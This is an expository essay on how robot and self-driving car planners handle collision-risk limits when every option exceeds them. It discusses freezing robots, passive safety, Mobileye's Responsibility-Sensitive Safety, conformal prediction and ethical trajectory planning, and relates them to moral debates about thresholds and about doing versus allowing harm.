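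The objection does less to weaken the comparison between the two arguments' structures, because the problem of risk does not depend on morality. Huemer argues that it affects any view on which one consideration outweighs every possible amount of another. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested one such view, that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. A donor who accepts this might have to choose between an art school and a charity for people whose lives are barely worth living. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, the art school gets everything, but if only certainty counts, masterpieces never affect the decision, because no donation is certain to produce one.

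A threshold brings back the problem of adding up, even when no one risks violating anyone's rights. Suppose two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Considered alone, each gift seems a mistake, since the money would do more good among the poor. Yet the chance that at least one artist produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so the two gifts together take priority.

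A limit on collision risk has the same structure whatever its purpose, so a frozen robot can be evidence about that structure. A single case is enough to refute the general claim that a limit above zero always leaves a useful act available. But it isn't evidence about whether killing is ever justified, or about how often people face risks they can't keep below a reasonable threshold.

### Stalling without a limit

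Robots can also stall when their planners have no collision limit. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* weighs closeness to people against progress toward the goal, with a weight of one million on closeness and 1,000 on progress. In the densest of its simulated crowds, the robot ran out of time in most trials. Enough progress could in principle outweigh any amount of closeness, but with these weights it seldom did.

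Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) observed a different kind of paralysis in an experiment reported in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They gave a small wheeled robot a simulator to predict what would happen to itself and others. Every half second, the robot simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. A second robot, standing in for a person, drove towards a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software and that it could not detect.

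The first robot chose the move that was least dangerous for the other robot, unless its choice made no difference to the other's safety, in which case it looked after itself. To explain the rule, Winfield and colleagues score danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision at 4. The robot may therefore bump into someone to stop them falling into the hole, which a strict collision limit would forbid. When only one robot was in danger, the rescuer intercepted it every time.

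The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at once. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs. The rescuer saved one robot in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14. These figures match the paper, which reports at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%. In the runs where the rescuer saved neither, there was clearly time to save one. Videos showed it starting towards one robot, detecting the other and turning back, until it was too late to save either.

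The rescuer dithered because it kept no memory of its last choice. It chose again every half second, and when two rescues were equally urgent, a slight change in position could reverse its choice. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful runs to chance, since small differences in when and where the robots started sometimes made one of them seem to be in danger first.

The robot dithered because of a near tie between two others, not because of a ban on harming people. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes the robot's ethics as consequentialist, because it chooses by predicted results. The robot's rule does give the other's safety complete priority over its own, but that priority didn't cause the dithering.

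The remedy is also different. The rescuer had two good options and needed only to choose one and keep to it. A reader of the blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov had already used this remedy in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and sticks to its choice. Winfield left out any such rule, partly because he thought ethicists rather than engineers should decide whom a robot saves. A tie-breaking rule would not help the robot at the edge of the cafeteria, because it has no feasible way forward to choose.

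## Whether stopping is safe, and whether it is blameless

A robot with no feasible way forward normally stops. Its planner exempts stopping from the limit on collision risk, although people can walk into a stationary robot and the estimated risk of staying put may also exceed that limit.

The exemption ensures that the robot always has a permitted act, but it needs a justification. Engineers have argued that a stationary robot is safe, and also that a collision with one is somebody else's fault.

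### Why a stationary robot counts as safe

A moving robot can have clear space around it and still be in danger. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, where no steering or braking can prevent a collision. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gives a general definition, under which a robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit something whatever path it takes.

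A planner that kept out of all such states would never have a collision, but this would require knowing how everyone nearby was going to move, possibly for ever. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, explain what happens when the planner has only people's maximum speeds to work with. The area that a person might have reached is then a growing disc that eventually covers the whole floor. No route is certain to stay clear of that person indefinitely, so the planner has to reject them all. This paralysis doesn't depend on probabilities, because the mere possibility of a collision rules a route out.

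They settle for passive safety, on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Passive safety means that if a collision happens, the robot will already be at rest. The planner then has to look ahead only for the time the robot needs to brake. Suppose a robot moving at one metre per second takes one second and half a metre to stop, and people may rush at it at up to 1.5 metres per second. Ignoring its reaction time, it needs two metres of clear space. At 0.3 metres per second, with the same brakes, it needs about half a metre, and when stationary it needs none.

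A planner can always obey this rule. The robot starts at rest, and at each step the planner allows only movements after which the robot could still brake to a halt before anyone could reach it. At least one such movement always exists, because the robot can follow the braking manoeuvre the planner checked at the previous step. Bouraine and colleagues also show that if everything that moves obeys the rule, nothing collides, since a collision requires at least one party to be moving.

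Not every machine has such a convenient fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the nearest equivalent is to fly in circles.

Passive safety always permits stopping because it defines a robot at rest as safe, even if somebody is already in contact with it. In the *TASC* simulations, people walked into the stopped robot, and passive safety would not have counted those collisions as failures. The rule makes more sense as a way to limit injury, since people are usually hurt less when they bump into a stationary robot than when a moving one hits them.

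In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues report that the stricter rule of avoiding every inevitable collision state makes a robot stop and wait too often in crowds, where such states are common. They replace the yes-or-no check with an estimated probability of collision and let the robot proceed if that probability is acceptable. This brings back a limit on collision probability, and the problem of what to do when every option exceeds it.

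### Stopping in a dangerous place

A robot can satisfy passive safety and still cause an accident. Suppose it rolls out five metres in front of a cyclist travelling at five metres per second, and stops half a second later. If the cyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at three metres per second squared, they need about nine metres to stop. They will hit the robot, which counts as passively safe because it had already stopped.

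Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, object that passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". They prefer passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. In the example, the robot would have to stay out of the cyclist's path unless it could stop at least nine metres ahead of the cyclist. The planner therefore needs information on how quickly others can react and how hard they can brake.

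Mitsch and colleagues use a computer to check proofs that controllers meet these standards, and also prove that a robot following them can still reach a goal and get through a junction under certain conditions. They call a robot safe if no collision can happen in which it is to blame, but who is to blame depends on which standard they choose. Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *SafeGuardPF*, equate being blameless with being at rest. That would clear the robot that stopped in front of the cyclist, but passive friendly safety would not. Mitsch and colleagues also consider a standard that holds the robot responsible for collisions at its front and sides, and holds whoever runs into its back responsible for those.

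### From never colliding to never being to blame

The best-known attempt to build blame into a driving rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model from the vehicle technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by arguing that it is impossible to guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. If a car on a motorway is surrounded by other cars and one of them swerves into it, there may be no way to avoid the collision. A rule against ever being surrounded would keep the car off any busy motorway, which "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

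This closely resembles the paralysis objection, but the company's researchers draw a different lesson from it than critics of absolutism do. They keep a strict rule, but it forbids the car from causing a collision rather than from being in one. They base this on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. A driver may make reasonable assumptions about what other people will do and need not prepare for the worst they physically could do.

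Mobileye's researchers turn the duty into five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and must take care where it cannot see well. It must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate how far a car has to stay behind the one in front:

> d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ⁄ 2b − v_f² ⁄ 2B

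Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at up to two metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at four. It covers about 10 metres before braking and 55 while braking. The front car brakes at eight metres per second squared and stops in 25 metres. The rear car therefore has to stay about 40 metres behind.

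If the distance falls below this figure, the rear car has to brake once its response time is over, and if it is already stationary, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule will never hit the one in front, as long as the front car does not brake harder than B or reverse. They extend the proof to more complicated roads and show that no cars would collide if everyone followed the rules.

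The required distance depends heavily on B, the assumed braking limit. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the distance in the example would rise from 40 metres to 65. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the figures, since these determine what drivers may expect of one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the model in a logic of obligations and permissions, describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving together with a permission to drive assertively. The line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts.

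The model also avoids one cause of freezing, which is that under a limit on the probability of collision, small risks from several cars add up to a total that forbids every move. Instead, a car works out the right response to each of the other cars separately, then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Probability still matters for the sensors, because a car that fails to detect someone cannot respond properly. The target for sensing is no more than one death in a billion hours of driving.

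A robot could still get stuck in a dense crowd. In one of the paper's examples, a car has to keep half a metre away from a person standing in a residential street, in case they start walking. The same rule would keep the centre of a robot half a metre wide 75 cm from everyone. At 0.8 people per square metre, a density at which every planner at Caltech usually failed, the circles the robot's centre must stay out of have a combined area 1.4 times that of the floor. Unless people bunched together, there would be little space left. Engineers could choose smaller distances for a slow robot, but even under a rule based on blame rather than collisions, they would have to justify those distances by what people can reasonably expect of the robot.

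Being blameless also differs from doing no harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car can no longer stop in time, the car is "not responsible". That seems a fair way to assign liability, but it is less convincing as a complete account of how to drive, because a considerate driver who saw a child hopping about at the kerb would slow down even on green.

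A car that never leaves the depot breaks none of the five rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not want that outcome, and they reject an interpretation of the duty of care that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust. They say a car that drove like that would block traffic. But they treat usefulness as a test of whether the rules are good, and they give the car no duty to keep out of other people's way when it stops.

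### Whether standing still can do harm

The exemption for stopping fits the common moral belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A robot that hits a pedestrian does harm. If a hospital robot waits outside a crowded corridor and a patient's blood arrives late, the robot seems only to have allowed harm. Many philosophers who accept moral constraints also hold that the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for giving someone else an equal benefit.

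Mogensen and MacAskill argue that these two beliefs together tell people to do as little as possible. Their argument does not require absolutism. It needs only the idea that harms people do count for more than harms they allow or benefits they provide. It starts with someone who drives to a supermarket:

1. The drive slightly delays other people, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A tiny change in timing means that a different child is born.
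2. That child grows up and affects many other people, who affect others in turn. Over time the drive leads to some deaths and prevents others.
3. The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues. But if doing harm counts for more, the rescues do not make up for the deaths.
4. If the driver stays at home, people will still die in the future, but the driver will only have allowed those deaths.
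5. So the driver should stay at home, and the same goes for almost anything else people do.

Mogensen and MacAskill compare the drive to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and the person who rolls gets a dollar either way. Most people who accept moral constraints would refuse to roll, because the chance of saving one person does not justify the chance of killing another. Mogensen and MacAskill present the conclusion as a reason to reconsider the two beliefs, or to accept a very demanding morality in which people devote their lives to improving the distant future, and not as a recommendation to sit still.

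One reply, from the philosopher James Lenman, is that people should ignore effects they cannot foresee. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that there is no sensible way to decide which effects count as unforeseeable. Ignoring every effect below a fixed probability would mean treating a chance of killing one person the same as an equal chance of killing a million.

Another reply is that the drive is fair to everyone, since it is as likely to help any given person as to hurt them. They answer this with a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance controlled by artificial intelligence. The ambulance will run over a person in its way if that is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board, and nobody can stop it. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, yet buying it still seems wrong. The comparison with the drive to the supermarket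 is imperfect, because the town would know exactly how the ambulance was going to kill people, whereas the driver has no idea how the trip might lead to a death.

A robot's planner looks only a few seconds ahead, so its calculation excludes remote effects on future generations. But a planner that counts the collisions the robot causes, and gives no weight to harm from delay, favours staying still in the same way. It would keep the hospital robot waiting no matter how badly the patient needed the blood.

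Mogensen and MacAskill acknowledge that the weakest part of their argument is the assumption that someone who stays still only allows things to happen. They discuss Jonathan Bennett's case of an earthquake that throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the person on top moves. Lying still seems to be killing in this case, and it would be wrong even if it saved five other people.

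On Bennett's explanation, people make something happen when it depends on a fact about their behaviour that rules out most of the ways they could have moved. Staying still meets this condition here, because nearly any movement would have let the person underneath breathe. Critics reply with the case of Henry, who lies daydreaming in a sealed room while dust settles and closes an electric circuit, setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Nearly any movement would have prevented this too, but Henry seems only to have let Bill die. Mogensen and MacAskill are unsure what makes the two cases different.

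A car that stops in a narrow street in front of an ambulance is more like the person on top than like Henry, because the car itself is the obstacle. It also drove there itself rather than being thrown there by an earthquake. If stopping there does harm, the belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it no longer justifies exempting the stop. The planner would then have to check standing still like any other option, and it might have no permissible option.

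### Machines that stop in the way

Driverless taxis have made this a practical question. In July, Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reported that the US road safety regulator had identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews and was demanding a solution from their makers. The companies had until the end of that month to make changes, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that emergency crews in San Francisco complained of blocked routes and slower responses, and that a city supervisor called for fines.

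Texas tightened its robotaxi rules to require licences and emergency response plans after the vehicles blocked emergency crews, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. That limit is generous, because a person whose heart has stopped can die within minutes.

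These incidents are evidence of the problems a stopped vehicle can cause, but not of how often planners freeze. A car can also stall because of a software fault or while waiting for a remote operator, and changing the collision limit would not help with either. The penalties show that lawmakers do not regard stopping as always blameless, but they do not settle whether blocking an ambulance counts as doing harm, because the law sometimes also punishes people for failing to act.

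Even passive friendly safety would not prevent such cases. A stopped car meets the standard if a fire engine behind it has enough room to brake without a collision, even though the fire engine is still stuck. A delivery robot that stopped across a dropped kerb could leave a wheelchair user stranded in the road without touching them. To cover these harms, a safety rule would have to address obstruction as well as collisions.

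### When braking is the least risky choice

Stopping has a better defence in the moments just before a crash. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, considers a self-driving car that is about to hit something and would hit something else if it swerved. Davnall argues that the car should nearly always brake as hard as it can in a straight line, whoever is in front of it, although philosophers often present the case as a choice between victims.

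The argument depends on how tyres grip. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily still, and static friction holds it there. If the tyre starts to slide, weaker kinetic friction takes over. Braking and turning both use the same limited static friction, so a car that swerves has less grip left for braking. If a manoeuvre requires more grip than the tyres can provide, the car skids and may spin.

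A small loss of braking can make a large difference to injuries. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking ten metres from a pedestrian. If it brakes at eight metres per second squared, it hits them at about 21 km/h. If it brakes half as hard because it is also steering, and the swerve fails, it hits them at about 38 km/h. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

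Davnall also objects to the common method of deciding which outcome would be best before considering risk. Braking is a controlled manoeuvre that reduces the speed of impact, while a swerving car might end up almost anywhere, but the two can look equally bad if their outcomes are treated as certain. The information that could favour swerving is also hard to get. A car's sensors may be unable to count the people in a group because those at the front hide those behind, and a frightened pedestrian might jump into the path of the swerve. Giving every car access to personal records would create new privacy risks without solving these problems.

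Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a page on the company's website, is more favourable to swerving. If something suddenly appears in front of the car, the car must move into the next lane as long as this would not cause another collision. That is impossible in Davnall's main case, where every path leads to a crash. But Davnall doubts that swerving would be wise even on a straight, empty road with one pedestrian, because the car would have to establish that its tyres would hold and that the verge had no hidden bumps or ditches. The disagreement is mostly about how much a car can establish in the moment.

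Another advantage of stopping is its simplicity. In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recommends that cars drive carefully enough that such dilemmas rarely arise or can be eased by stopping quickly. In an emergency, a car could follow general rules such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in its lane. These rules would sometimes lead to the wrong choice, but Walker Smith thinks waiting for perfect ones could delay technology that might save many lives. Davnall adds that other road users already expect cars to brake in an emergency and can react more easily to that than to a sudden swerve.

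The case is less clear when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car that a large lorry is following closely. The least harmful response is probably to brake gently and hit the tarpaulin. An emergency stop could cause a serious crash, although Davnall says the driver following too closely would be at fault. Davnall still leans towards braking hard as a general policy, because a car trying to judge which objects were worth hitting might mistake a person for something harmless.

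Davnall limits the firmest conclusion to cases where the car's own motion is the main source of danger. Braking removes that danger, so a robot has good reason to stop when someone steps in front of it. The same reasoning doesn't justify staying there once the robot has stopped. If it is blocking a fire engine, the danger comes from its failure to move.

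## Loosening the limit or weighing collisions against delay

Since stopping can be dangerous too, engineers have looked for better options for a robot with no feasible plan. They can measure risk more accurately and adjust the limit accordingly. They can let the robot take the least bad plan when every plan breaks the limit. Or they can have the robot always weigh risk against delay. Each option changes the moral rule the robot follows as well as its software.

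### Measuring how wrong the forecasts are

A planner with a collision limit often models its forecast errors as normally distributed. Conformal prediction instead uses a record of past errors to draw a region around each predicted position, large enough to contain the person's actual position at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time.

Suppose a planner has made 99 forecasts of where people would be one second later, and an engineer has ranked the errors from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it will be no larger than the 95th. A circle of that radius around the next forecast will contain the person 95% of the time. If the 95th error was 40 cm, the robot has to keep an extra 40 cm away from the predicted position.

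The method works no matter how crude the forecasts are, because poor forecasts produce larger circles. It also avoids probability dilution, in which greater uncertainty lowers the estimated risk.

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new prediction errors come from the same source as the earlier ones, and people walk differently when a robot is around. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier method measured its errors in a simulated crowd with no robot in it. Another method keeps measuring errors while the robot drives, but it guarantees only a long-run average, so the robot needs a long warm-up.

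Huang and colleagues' planner first makes a plan as if its forecasts were exact. It then simulates the crowd several times with the robot following that plan, and measures how far the simulated people stray from the forecasts. Those errors set the size of the circles. The planner makes a new plan that stays outside the circles, and the cycle repeats, usually three times.

In 100 simulated trips among ten people, people stayed inside their circles for the whole 1.25-second forecast 93% of the time with the new method, compared with 85% for circles based on a crowd without a robot. The trips took about 11 seconds with either method. However, the more accurate circles did not prevent more collisions, since the robot arrived safely in 98% of trips with the new method and 99% with the old one. The test was also favourable because the people in it followed the same rules as the people in the planner's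 own simulations, which real pedestrians would not do.

Small risks also add up here, as they do under a collision limit. Huang and colleagues let each circle miss 5% of the time, and their guarantee for a whole plan subtracts 5% from 100% for every person at every step. With ten people and five steps, the subtractions total 250%, so nothing is guaranteed. To guarantee 95% safety for the whole plan in this way, each circle could miss only once in a thousand times. The engineer would need at least 999 past errors to set the radius, and with exactly 999, the radius would have to equal the largest.

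Larger circles leave the robot less room, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner sometimes finds no feasible plan. The robot then continues with its last feasible plan instead of stopping, but the guarantee runs out after 1.25 seconds. They suggest that a future version could adjust the permitted rate of misses depending on whether a feasible plan exists. That could prevent freezing, but the limit would then be loosest in the densest crowds, and it would give people little protection if it loosened whenever it would otherwise stop the robot.

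Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, save space by changing the shape of the regions. Forecast errors are often larger in one direction than in others, so a circle wide enough for the worst direction takes up unneeded floor space in the rest. They use ellipses that stretch in the direction of past errors and change size after each forecast. With a target of one miss in ten, a miss increases the ellipse's scale nine times as much as a hit reduces it, so the size settles where about one forecast in ten misses. In two kinds of unfamiliar crowd, the ellipses covered 60% less floor on average than circles did and contained the person more often.

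The robot in this study learned by trial and error, and the ellipses affected its training. A moment of contact cost it three points, and coming close to someone or entering an ellipse could cost it points too. Whenever the worst 5% of recent runs cost more than eight points on average, the training put more weight on safety. Li and colleagues then tested the robot among 20 simulated people in a 12-metre square, and compared it with GenSafeNav, an earlier learned planner that uses circles:

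| Crowd | Runs with a collision, GenSafeNav | Runs with a collision, new planner |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training crowds | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Streams crossing the robot's route | 26.8% | 21.4% |
| Streams merging ahead of the robot | 19.9% | 13.3% |
| People who suddenly speed up | 30.1% | 24.3% |

The ellipses account for only part of the improvement. A version with the new training but the old circles collided in 25.1% of runs among people who suddenly sped up, so nearly all the gain there came from the training. The new planner also let the robot come closer to people. The ellipses were least reliable in the unfamiliar crossing and merging crowds, where accurate regions would be most useful. In those crowds, they contained the person between 79% and 88% of the time on average, short of the 90% target.

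Engineers can use conformal prediction to calculate how large a region must be to miss once in twenty forecasts, but not to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Huang and colleagues chose 5% and Li and colleagues chose 10%. The budget of eight points appears in a list of training settings, alongside the learning rates. This remedy rests on the assumptions that some level of risk is acceptable and that the engineers may choose it for everyone in the crowd. A supporter of the threshold view can accept the first without the second. Better measurement makes the chosen figure more meaningful, but it doesn't resolve the philosophical objections to thresholds.

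### Taking the least bad plan

The planner that Trevisan and colleagues designed keeps a 5% limit but always returns a plan. At each step, it calculates a cost for risk in two parts:

> cost of risk = w₁P + w₂ if P is above 5%
> cost of risk = w₁P otherwise

P is the estimated probability of hitting anyone. The weight w₁ is the penalty for a collision that is sure to happen, so a 10% chance adds a tenth of it. The weight w₂ is the large penalty that normally rules out any plan over the limit. When every candidate plan is over the limit, w₂ is added to all of them, and the planner has to choose by the other terms.

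Suppose a hospital robot has three candidate plans, each of which breaks the limit at one step. A plan loses one point for each second of delay and 10,000 points for breaking the limit. The table leaves out the 10,000-point penalty because it is the same for all three plans. All the figures are invented.

| Plan | Chance of collision | Delay | Cost if w₁ = 100 | Cost if w₁ = 500 | Cost if w₁ = 5,000 |
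|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight through | 12% | 0 s | **12** | 60 | 600 |
| Go round the edge | 7% | 10 s | 17 | **45** | 360 |
| Wait | 6% | 30 s | 36 | 60 | **330** |

The robot goes straight through at the lowest penalty weight, goes round the edge at the middle one, and waits at the highest. At the lowest weight, the engineer has in effect decided that saving one second is worth a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of hitting someone, and the limit no longer affects the choice. If waiting carried a 4% risk instead of 6%, it would incur no penalty, and the robot would wait at all three weights.

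The size of the penalty matters too. If it were only ten points, it would not deter a robot that gives collisions the least weight. That robot would go straight through even when waiting was within the limit, because going through would total 22 points and waiting 34.

Since the penalty applies at each step that breaches the limit, the number of breaches can matter more than their severity. If a collision counts for 500 points, a plan with a 6% risk at each of two steps incurs 20,060 points. A plan with a 40% risk at a single step incurs 10,200, so the planner chooses it if the delays are similar. A penalty that grew with the size of each breach would avoid this.

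In simulations with twelve pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs and took 19.9 seconds on average. A planner that brakes when it can't find a feasible plan succeeded in 96% of runs and took 21.3 seconds. One that ignored uncertainty in its forecasts was the fastest, at 19.0 seconds, but succeeded in only 43% of runs. These results don't show how well the least-bad-plan rule works by itself, because the braking planner also followed its route more closely, which often put the robot in riskier positions.

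The six-metre-wide corridor was also fairly empty. The robot's speed and time imply a journey of about 35 metres, so there were about 0.06 people per square metre, about a tenth of the density at which the reactive planner stopped in the Caltech dining hall. In a 65-second test with a real robot and five pedestrians, the highest estimated risk was 5.4%, just over the limit, and the robot hit nobody.

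This remedy rests on the moral idea that if every option breaks a rule, one should break it as little as possible. A threshold view needs some such addition for cases like the driver with failed brakes, who has no option under the limit. Many people who reject consequentialism could accept this idea. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review article about the ethics of driverless cars, recounts an argument by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A judge may not have an innocent person executed to prevent a riot, because the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. But the driver of a runaway tram who must hit either five people or one faces two duties not to harm, and may choose the lesser harm. A robot whose plans all exceed the limit seems to be in the tram driver's position.

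However, a moral constraint does not tell people to minimise wrongs, even their own. Suppose the robot could push one person aside now and so avoid a greater risk of hitting two others three seconds later. A planner that adds up risks over a four-second plan could choose the push. Someone who believes in constraints could object that the robot would be using that person's body to clear its way. If the robot could have stopped instead, the claim that it would otherwise have hit more people is no defence.

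The robot may also be partly responsible for the emergency. It could follow a series of plans just under the limit and reach a position where no plan meets it. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen because people don't always move as predicted. A driver who speeds into a junction and then chooses the least harmful crash has still done something wrong. Their planner partly addresses the problem by also penalizing risk below the limit, which tends to keep the robot out of such situations. With twelve pedestrians, the highest collision probability during a run averaged 4.0% for their planner and 5.1% for the braking planner.

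### Putting a price on risk

A planner could also weigh risk against delay all the time instead of only in emergencies. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) designed such a planner for self-driving cars in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They cite the freezing robot problem as a reason cars must accept some risk of collision.

They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from zero to one. The harm depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at ten metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. The model also takes into account the angle of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person, but ignores age, gender and damage to property. Unlike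 a limit on collisions, it can therefore distinguish a nudge from a fatal crash. It would need changes for a slow delivery robot, because it gives some harm even when the change in speed is zero, as Geisslinger (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*.

The planner combines five principles:

- **Total risk:** keep the average risk to everyone involved as low as possible.
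- **Equality:** keep the differences between people's risks small.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** reduce the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to risks that fall on people who helped to create them, for example by breaking a traffic rule.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** reject any plan above a set level of risk, unless every plan is above it.

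The first four make up the penalty for risk, which the planner adds to the penalties for delay and discomfort. The last is a limit, so the planner does not rely entirely on penalties. When no plan is within the limit, it ignores delay and discomfort and minimises the penalty for risk alone. In the hospital example, if the three possible collisions were equally harmful and only one person was at risk, this rule would make the robot wait. Lee-Stronach's strict rule also puts avoiding wrongdoing before every other benefit, but it always applies, whereas the planner's rule applies only when every plan exceeds the limit.

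The principles can conflict. Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist, at a risk of nine in a million to the cyclist and one in a million to its passenger, or move towards a lorry, at a risk of six in a million to each. Passing close to the cyclist has a lower average risk, five in a million rather than six, but the two people's risks differ by eight in a million instead of being equal. If average risk and equality have equal weight, the car moves towards the lorry. If equality has a tenth of the weight of average risk, the car passes close to the cyclist.

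Equality alone could favour exposing two people to risks of 50 in a million each over risks of two and three in a million. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticise this use of ethical principles. According to a later paper on driving ethics, they object that some of the principles were taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. Geisslinger defends the mixture of principles as an improvement on existing planners, but does not claim that it is a perfect solution. Moral considerations often conflict, but when they do, the car's behaviour depends on the weights, which the principles don't specify.

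Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared the 100 highest estimated risks for each group with those under a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk. Their planner exposed the car to similar risks and other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower ones. The total harm to other road users in the simulated accidents was about the same with both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

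A stricter limit on estimated risk doesn't guarantee less harm. In the thesis, total harm over the 2,000 scenarios was 15.2 with no maximum acceptable risk. It fell to 12.0 with a maximum of one in 100,000, then rose to 12.7 with one in a million, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Geisslinger attributes the rise to simulated vehicles that don't react to a car that slows down or stops, and so may hit it. Real drivers would often avoid it.

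The thesis also describes a car stuck behind a slow scooter. The further the car's speed falls below its target, the more risk the planner will accept to overtake. The car overtakes if there is no maximum acceptable risk, but stays behind if the maximum is one in ten million. A cafeteria robot that treated delay this way would accept more risk as the crowd slowed it down, so diners would face more risk because other people had been in its way.

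Weighing collisions against delay assumes that gains to some people can outweigh harm to another. Suppose a planner treats one minute saved as worth a one-in-a-million risk of death. Over a million trips, it could save a minute on each, nearly two years in total, and be expected to kill one person. Someone who accepts a moral constraint against killing will probably object that the person killed gains nothing from the time other people save.

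Geisslinger and colleagues point out that society already makes such trade-offs, because it implicitly weighs risk against the flow of traffic when it sets speed limits. This is a good reply for roads, where most of the people at risk are also travelling. It is less convincing for a diner who risks being knocked over so that somebody else's parcel arrives sooner. Hölzer raises the related worry that a fall in the total number of crashes could hide a shift of risk from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. The principles of equality and priority for the worst-off are meant to prevent that, but they can do so only if they are given enough weight.

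### Whose risk the planner counts

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car estimates a low risk because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver has only just seen the car and may feel in serious danger.

They argue that planners, including the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, calculate risk only from the car's perspective. Their own planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do, and how badly a collision would affect them. The criticism is more convincing about uncertainty than about harm, since the formula in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner already accounts for a pedestrian being hurt far more than the people in a car.

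Tolksdorf and colleagues compare three versions of their planner. The egoistic version counts risk only from the car's perspective, the altruistic version counts it only from other people's, and the collective version averages the two. They ran all three in 683 simulated scenarios at a junction, at a merging point and on a motorway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own estimated risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%.

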